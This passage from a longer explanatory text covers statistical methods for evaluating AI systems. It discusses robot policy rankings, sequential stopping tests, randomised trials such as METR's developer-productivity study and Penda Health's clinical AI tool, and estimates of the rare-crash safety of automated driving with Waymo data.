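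Some evidence suggests that the ranking holds outside RoboArena. *MESA* (2026) compared RoboArena's scores with success rates in a simulated benchmark and found that both put the policies in broadly the same order. But it had retrained the policies on simulated data. The versions trained on real robots succeeded too rarely in the simulator to rank.

### Toyota's fixed stations

The Toyota Research Institute's approach is better at isolating causes. Evaluators work at fixed robot stations and don't know which policy is running. They carry out 50 hardware trials for each combination of task, policy and condition.

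| | RoboArena | Toyota |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Wherever evaluators take the robot | Fixed stations |
| Tasks | Each evaluator's choice | Set in advance |
| Trials | Two policies, usually once each per scene | 50 per task, policy and condition |
| Best suited to | Checking whether a difference holds across many scenes | Finding out what causes a difference |

At a fixed station, researchers can change one thing, such as the table covering, and measure how much the success rate falls. The number of trials rises quickly, since testing three policies on five tasks under two conditions takes 1,500 trials if each combination is run 50 times. Even then, when researchers compare two policies on one task under one condition, they can reliably distinguish a success rate of 60% from 85%, but not from 70%.

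A company that can run both kinds of test could use the fixed station to choose between two training methods, then run paired trials in many places to check that the chosen method still performs better.

### Stopping early without more false results

Both approaches waste trials if one policy is clearly better, because the team keeps testing after the answer is obvious. But a team can't run an ordinary significance test after every few trials and stop when it shows a difference, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies rises to about 19%.

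Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed one that works like a series of bets on the new policy:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Before each pair of trials, choose a stake ξ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
3. After the trials, multiply the evidence score by 1 + ξ × (new policy's progress − old policy's progress), with progress measured from 0 to 1.
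4. Declare the new policy better if the evidence score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error limit. Otherwise, stop at a maximum number of trials set beforehand.

If the new policy is no better, the evidence score does not grow on average, whatever the stakes. Because the score starts at 1 and stays positive, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every trial.

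With a constant stake of 0.5 and simple success or failure, a scene multiplies the evidence score by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds, halves it if only the old policy succeeds, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss are enough to stop, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. With two losses, it needs 11 wins. Partial progress also counts, so scores of 0.8 for the new policy and 0.6 for the old would multiply the evidence by 1.1.

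On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance. The saving is smaller when the policies perform similarly, and the test may reach its maximum number of trials without a decision, which would not show that the policies are equally good.

Comparing many policies also raises the chance of a false result. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so a 5% error rate per pair would produce about one false result on average if all seven were equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the pairs, but then each pair needs stronger evidence. AnyRank starts with such a division, but once it has settled a pair, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs. It also concentrates new trials on the policies in those pairs.

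For four RoboArena policies, AnyRank used roughly half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction. The savings varied more with artificial data. AnyRank ranked ten policies in 3,259 trials instead of 5,191, with at most 5,000 trials each. For 20 policies with at most 500 trials each, it used 9,075 trials instead of 9,220, but it settled 182 of the 190 pairs instead of 175.

The error limit also assumes that the team draws its scenes independently from the places it wants to describe, so a team that stops early still needs trials in many places.

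## Randomised trials with the people who use the system

Paired trials can show which of two robots performs better, but a hospital or software company usually wants to know whether its staff do better work with an AI system than without it. Even a very capable system may not help if people ignore its advice, spend too long checking it or already know what it tells them. To find out whether a system helps, researchers have to give it to some people at random and compare their work with that of people who don't have it.

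### Why chance should decide

Suppose a clinic chain offers an AI adviser to 100 clinicians, and the adviser has no effect. Half of the clinicians are careful and make errors in 10% of visits, while the other half make errors in 20%. If 40 of the careful clinicians and 10 of the others choose to use the adviser, its users will make errors in 12% of visits and the non-users in 18%. From this comparison, the chain would wrongly conclude that the adviser reduces errors by a third.

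Comparing the same clinicians before and after the launch leaves the study without a control group, so a flu season at the same time could change the error rate. Random assignment deals with both problems, as it did in the Oxford study of chatbots and medical scenarios. The groups can still differ by chance, but a confidence interval takes that into account.

A randomised trial measures the effect of offering a system, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose a tool cuts the error rate from 20% to 15% when people use it. If a fifth of the people who are given it never open it, and a fifth of the control group get access some other way (which researchers call contamination), the error rates will be 16% in the first group and 19% in the control group. The measured effect is three points instead of five, and the trial needs about 2.8 times as many participants to detect it.

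### Tasks, people, clinics or weeks

The researchers also have to decide what to assign.

| Unit | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compares people with themselves, so a small group may be enough | People can hold back tasks, or apply what they learned from the AI to tasks without it |
| Person | Suits tools that people learn to use over time | Colleagues share advice, and people differ in skill |
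| Clinic or team | Keeps the groups apart | There are few units, and they may differ a lot |
| Time period | Lets a whole site switch together | Habits carry over from one period to the next |

Randomising larger units usually reduces contamination but also makes estimates less precise, because patients of the same clinician or clinic tend to have similar outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) planned for about 9,000 patients and 100 clinicians. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which makes 9,000 patients as informative as 6,000 independent ones. If they had randomised the 16 clinics instead, and patients within a clinic were as alike as patients of one clinician, the design effect would have been about 4.2, and the 9,000 patients would have been only as informative as about 2,200 independent ones.

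Randomly assigning tasks is the most efficient choice if each task is separate, because a fast worker then contributes to both sides of the comparison. But a trial with few people, like a robot trial in few homes, provides little evidence about other people or homes.

### Experienced programmers with early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, assigned tasks. They worked for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had five steps:

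1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to repair, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work for $150 an hour, usually while recording the screen.
4. Another developer normally reviewed the result, as the project's rules required.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

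The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
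| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but the work took 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin toss. Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

Earlier studies had mostly found gains. In two experiments with set tasks, AI reduced the time by 56% and 21%, but one of those tasks was to write a very basic web server, which closely resembles material in a model's training data. Other studies measured output in real workplaces, such as lines of code, and found increases of 14% to 51%. That measure would have been misleading here, because developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected task time when AI was allowed, yet the work took longer. Becker and colleagues fixed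 the tasks before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed, so longer code could not count as more work done.

Developers knew when they had AI and reported their own times, which could have biased the result. But they thought AI was helping them, so any wishful reporting would probably have hidden part of the slowdown. The screen recordings show that most developers followed the rules. Becker and colleagues found 3 cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and developers used AI in 83.6% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

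The recordings also point to possible causes of the slowdown. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down more on tasks they knew well, which suggests that the AI was less useful when they already knew where everything was. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately.

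The 19% figure applies to experts working on familiar projects with the tools of February to June 2025. Programmers starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have gained time even with those tools. The finding that developers misjudged the effect by about 40 points is more likely to hold for later tools, because it concerns how well people judge their own speed. A company that uses a staff survey to measure time savings could make the same mistake with any model.

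### A follow-up that lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February 2026, METR published the new estimates but called them unreliable (METR, 2026).

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
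| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that some developers had come to find AI so useful that they no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to join the trial. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made that risk less attractive.

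Suppose AI reduces the time a developer needs by 5% on 60% of tasks and by 40% on the rest, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is 19%. If the developer submits only tasks of the first kind, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. The coin toss is still fair, so 5% is correct for the submitted tasks, but it is a poor estimate of the saving across all of the developer's work.

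Other problems arose after random assignment and can bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If they mainly abandoned long tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Counting the waiting time would understate the time AI saved.

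METR therefore thinks that the true saving was probably larger than the estimates show. This is reasonable, but the trial can't show how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post, reanalysed the published data and found an average saving of 6%, and 12% for tasks on which developers had expected to save at least an hour. The overall figure rose to 20% under the assumption that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown large gains. The blogger chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced larger differences, and presents the 20% as a rough illustration rather than a best guess.

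The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, which would have made the AI look somewhat less useful in that trial too.

When it published the February results, METR was still considering how to change the design. Each of its main options has a cost:

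- Shorter trials with higher pay would make a spell without AI easier to accept, but would leave less time to observe long projects.
- Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none would remove most of the reason to hold back individual tasks. But enthusiasts would be even less willing to join, and the estimate would be less precise.
- Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent them from choosing, but would lose the familiar projects that made the first trial realistic.

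The developers objected to doing half of their work without AI, so it might also help if METR randomly allowed AI on 80% of tasks. The trial would then need about 56% more tasks for the same precision, which seems reasonable if it keeps the keenest users in the trial. METR could combine this with higher pay for the tasks without AI.

### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have completed three years of study and a supervised year of practice, treat most patients there. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they make the final decision.

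From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The trial compared 57 clinicians with the tool to 49 without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

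| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These are relative reductions. The figures for treatment imply that errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so they were still very common.

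The raters judged what clinicians had written, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care, particularly for medical history. Doctors who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Penda achieved these results by combining the tool with coaching. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left serious (red) ones unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the tool ran in shadow mode. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and showed each one how they ranked. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction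 in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. The second figure reflects both AI Consult and the coaching, so a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller reduction.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said that they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients. If 6% of the missing patients in the AI group and 5% of those in the control group were still unwell, the overall rates would be 5.2% and 4.7%, and the control group would have the better result.

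All 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey thought it had improved their care. They may be right about their decisions, but METR's programmers were just as confident that AI had sped up their work, and they were wrong.

Hiding the alerts in the control group improved the comparison but raised an ethical problem. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had issued several hidden red alerts recommending closer checks. Nobody could know beforehand whether clinicians would act on such alerts, and an infant in the AI group also died despite red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen. Even so, a trial that hides warnings about life-threatening conditions should send the most serious ones to a supervisor. This could save a life, though it would slightly reduce the difference between the groups.

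OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyse the data and write the paper. Penda employees were also co-authors, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much that interest could affect the findings, but findings from an independent team would be more convincing.

### The second trial at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult again from 22 April to 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

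The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or a harmful mistake. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and kept calling those they could not reach. They lost contact with 90 patients, about 1%.

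| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment can reverse the direction of the estimate because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The AI group saw 1,088 patients at the Zimmerman clinic and 90 at Pipeline, while the control group saw 401 at Zimmerman and 585 at Pipeline.

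In an invented example, the tool reduces failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the AI group's patients attend the clinic with the higher failure rate.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Together | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The adjustment is therefore sensible, but the interval is still compatible with no effect. The true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned for a drop from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients at the same design effect, using the earlier sample-size formula for comparing two systems. Agweyu and colleagues mention a figure of more than 100,000 for deaths and hospital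 admissions.

The tool again improved the notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that a note contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The panel also judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. This trial offered clinicians no extra incentives, so it is a better guide than the first study to what happens when a clinic simply switches the tool on.

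Contamination may also have hidden some of the benefit. A software error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 visits, and colleagues in the same building could share advice. Prior use probably mattered more. The first study had ended four days before this trial began, so unless Penda kept everyone in their original groups, some clinicians in the new control group had just used the tool for 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. If they kept those habits, the second trial was partly comparing clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who had already learned from using it.

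### Rules to settle before the first participant

Many of these problems are common enough that researchers have begun to write standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. According to the paper, no one has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. However, most of the advice is well established in other fields.

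**Preregistration.** The team should publish a dated plan stating its main outcome, sample size and analysis before it collects any data. PATH (2025) announced the second Penda trial in March, a month before the first patient enrolled, and the researchers also entered it in a public registry. Preregistration matters here because the trial measured many outcomes, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. Agweyu and colleagues found that patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, more than the $0.04 that the model cost per patient. They had not planned this comparison, so it justifies further study but doesn't prove that the tool pays for itself. Publicity calls for the same caution. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a secondary outcome, and the text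 below it reports the lack of a clear benefit to patients.

The guidelines recommend pinning the model version, just as a team would freeze a prototype before its formal trial. If that is impossible, the team should at least record the version used for every task or visit. Agweyu and colleagues name the model, its settings and the full prompt, which is more than many studies do. But they describe the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although the trial began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the label is wrong, and a log of the version used at each visit would show which.

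The team should measure adherence, meaning how often people use the system, and how often the control group uses it or something similar. The main analysis should still count everyone in the group they were assigned to (intention-to-treat analysis). If researchers removed clinicians who ignored the alerts, the AI group would contain only the more attentive ones, and the comparison would have the same flaw as one between volunteers and everyone else. Agweyu and colleagues called their analysis intention-to-treat but left out about 11% of the patients who had agreed to take part, mostly because clinicians outside the trial or clinicians from both groups had treated them. The later exclusions were almost equal in the two groups, so they probably did little harm to the comparison.

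**Missing data.** Before the trial, the team should decide how to pursue missing answers and how to handle those it never gets. Afterwards, it should report how many are missing in each group and how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. Even a small share can matter when the outcome is rare. The second Penda trial lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, enough to matter when each group had only about 100 failures.

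The most disputable rule in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is that new claims about the effects of AI need a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the system had no effect.) At 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first Penda study would meet it, but METR's 19% slowdown would count only as suggestive. The threshold makes sense for a company that claims a benefit, since the company can run a larger trial. For evidence of harm, it could delay a warning that patients need, so a team should not wait for that level of proof before investigating or stopping.

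The guidelines also provide a template for the final claim, which includes the people, the system, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For METR's first trial, the claim would be roughly that among 16 experienced developers working on familiar open-source projects between February and June 2025, permission to use AI increased completion time by an estimated 19% (2% to 39%) compared with working without AI. Applying the figure to other programmers or newer tools requires further evidence.

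## Estimating rare failures in automated driving

The second Penda trial was too small to measure an effect on treatment failures, which affected about 2% of its patients. Deaths on the road are far rarer. In the United States in 2013, about one person died for every 92 million miles driven. A company could test an automated car for years without a death, but that would not mean the car is safe. The company would still need to estimate how high the true death rate could be, given that nobody has died yet.

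### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A high p would make a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record is only 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n deaths per mile, a team that drove n miles would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one death. Even with no deaths, the 50,000 miles that California requires in each testing phase could only show that the rate is below 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, about 5,500 times the human rate.

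In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, turned the formula round to ask how far automated cars would have to drive. Showing a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death raises the bound to 4.74/n and the required distance to 435 million miles. Two deaths raise it to 578 million.

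Even a very good car could easily fail this test.

| Car's true death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

### Why showing an improvement takes longer

Suppose a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by 6 or 7, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be statistically significant, and the car would miss the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the company needs

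n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]² ≈ 11 billion miles

where λ₀ is the human rate per mile and λ₁ the car's rate. If the car were only 5% better, the distance would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for more common events.

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
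| A rate 20% better, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly affects the estimate of 11 billion miles, because a car 20% better than human drivers would have about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters a great deal for a car 80% better, for which the formula gives 177 million miles and an exact calculation gives about 578 million. The formula's result is even lower than the 275 million miles needed with no deaths.

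The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. A company that takes decades to collect its miles may therefore compare its cars with an outdated benchmark.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its crash rates online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals ignore uncertainty in the human rate.

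| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figures include every crash regardless of fault, and the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes (88 instead of 169), since a careful car can still be hit from behind.

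Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Over the 7.1 million miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The comparison with drivers of recent models suggests that newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

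### Matching the human drivers

A comparison like this depends on choosing the right human drivers. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage from the counties where it operates and makes four adjustments:

- **Place:** it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.
- **Road and vehicle type:** it leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.
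- **Under-reporting:** it raises the human injury rate because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. It does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbags.
- **Units:** it counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Using the first figure would make Waymo look about twice as dangerous as it is.

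Without the correction for under-reporting, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 74%. Waymo could not match the benchmark by time of day because the official mileage is an annual average. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so comparing Waymo with it can show whether Waymo improves on current traffic, but not whether it drives better than a sober, attentive person. A benchmark for sober, attentive drivers would require their mileage, which nobody knows.

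### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removes minor crashes from the automated-driving data, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human data. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety agency, NHTSA. They merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents and removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

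Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The two sets of human injury rates show how much the choice of area matters.

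| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Same, without the under-reporting correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The Waymo and IIHS benchmark rates almost match for Phoenix and Los Angeles, although they cover different periods. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high even without the correction, probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense city while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo therefore calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures give 76%. Waymo's weighting is better in principle because its cars did not drive evenly across the region, but it depends on a model that the company applied to its own record. Both methods show a large reduction, so it is much more certain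 that injury crashes fell than by exactly how much.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies write, and two of its authors co-wrote, with Waymo researchers, guidelines for such comparisons. The wording of the descriptions can matter. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle hit the other, based on crash descriptions from all operators. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Human readers may do better, but they work from the same text. Jang's analysis of rear-end crashes therefore uses the recorded points of contact. In the more severe of these crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from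 behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Critics also point out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. The robotaxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the reduction in severe collisions.

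Waymo also decides what to emphasise. In release notes, Waymo (2025) describes refocusing its website on the most severe outcomes, which matter most, and the company still offers figures on minor crashes for download. More importantly, other operators do not publish comparable mileage, so Waymo's results cannot be generalised to all automated cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed considerably more often.

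### What the mileage can settle

Waymo has now driven enough miles to show that its cars have had fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than average drivers on ordinary streets in its main cities. The mileage is also now enough for some narrower comparisons, such as crashes with cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted only three of these, and their uncertainty interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. By June 2026, Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by its benchmark.

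Fatal crash rates are harder to estimate. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. The 3/n upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

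Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there were no deaths, and it uses a national benchmark. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. A count of zero or one for Waymo would be good evidence of a lower rate, while a count of two would fall just short. The comparison is rough because the IIHS areas include faster roads than those Waymo mostly uses. Waymo does not show fatal crashes separately, arguing that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Publishing the number with a wide interval would still tell readers more than leaving it out.

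Freeways and snow also remain open. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its current cities get little snow.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

Before driverless cars had driven far enough to compare their crash rates, journalists and investors often looked at disengagements, the moments when a test car's automation switches off or its safety driver takes over. For years, companies testing in California had to report them. Dividing miles driven by disengagements seems to give a simple ranking of the companies.

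Suppose two companies use equally good software. One tests in a quiet suburb and tells its drivers to take over only when a collision looks likely. It reports one disengagement per 20,000 miles. The other tests downtown, tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and reports one per 2,000 miles. The first company looks ten times better. The second could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but that would make its tests more dangerous.

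*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) questions the validity of comparing companies using California's disengagement reports. A disengagement does not necessarily mean danger, companies choose different routes, and the reports leave out simulations, private roads and tests in other states. California's Department of Motor Vehicles does not present the reports as a comparison between companies. The paper makes a similar criticism of NHTSA's crash reports, which contain duplicates and no mileage. Without mileage, crash counts can make a company with more cars look less safe even if each of its cars is safer.

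Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", under which anyone using operating data to compare systems should first state the claim, the outcome, the mileage or other exposure, the conditions, how events entered the record, and who controlled the data. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on real data. It would still rule out a ranking by disengagements, because the companies' reports lack most of that information.

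Disengagements can help engineers who are working on one car, if the routes and the rules for drivers stay the same. Engineers can also simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, to tell which takeovers avoided real danger and which were only cautious.

### Substitutes for waiting

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their vehicles are safe by test-driving alone before launch, and recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. Any method that measures other events instead of deaths relies on an assumption about how those events relate to deaths.

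Minor crashes are common enough to study early. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo considered 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. Predicting serious crashes from minor ones requires the ratio between them to be the same for machines and people, and Waymo's later figures show that it is not. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about 10 serious ones, but Waymo had 3. The method overestimated serious crashes here, but it would underestimate them for a car that rarely has minor collisions and occasionally fails to detect a red light.

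Near misses are more common than crashes, but they are a good substitute for comparing automated cars with human drivers only if both have the same ratio of crashes to near misses. If human drivers have one crash per 1,000 near misses and automated cars have one per 500, an automated car with half as many near misses is no safer. The ratio could be lower for automated cars because a computer may brake sooner than a person, or higher because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not record a near miss at all.

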